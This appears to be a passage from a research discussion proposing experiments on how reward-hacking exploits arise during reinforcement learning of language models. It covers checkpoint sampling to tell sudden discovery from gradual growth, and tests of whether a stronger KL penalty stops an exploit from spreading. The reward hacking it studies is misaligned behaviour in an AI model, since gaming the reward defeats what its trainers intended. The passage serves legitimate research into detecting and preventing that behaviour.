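Adding prompts is a cleaner test of discovery than adding outputs per prompt, because the number of outputs per prompt affects the advantages. Researchers could also save checkpoints and, once an exploit has taken over, draw a very large sample from each earlier checkpoint to measure how often the exploit appears. A steady rise from the first checkpoint indicates slow growth, while a rate that stays at its starting level and then jumps indicates discovery.

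Deng and colleagues already have runs at two values of the KL penalty coefficient β and plan to release the data. But both values are so weak that finding exploits starting at similar steps would reveal little. A more useful experiment would compare β = 0 with values of 0.3 and above, because 0.3 is the lowest value at which the penalty could keep an exploit that starts in 0.09% of outputs from reaching half of them. The experiment would need several seeds per value, a direct count of exploits at every step, and hundreds of training steps after the reward levels off.
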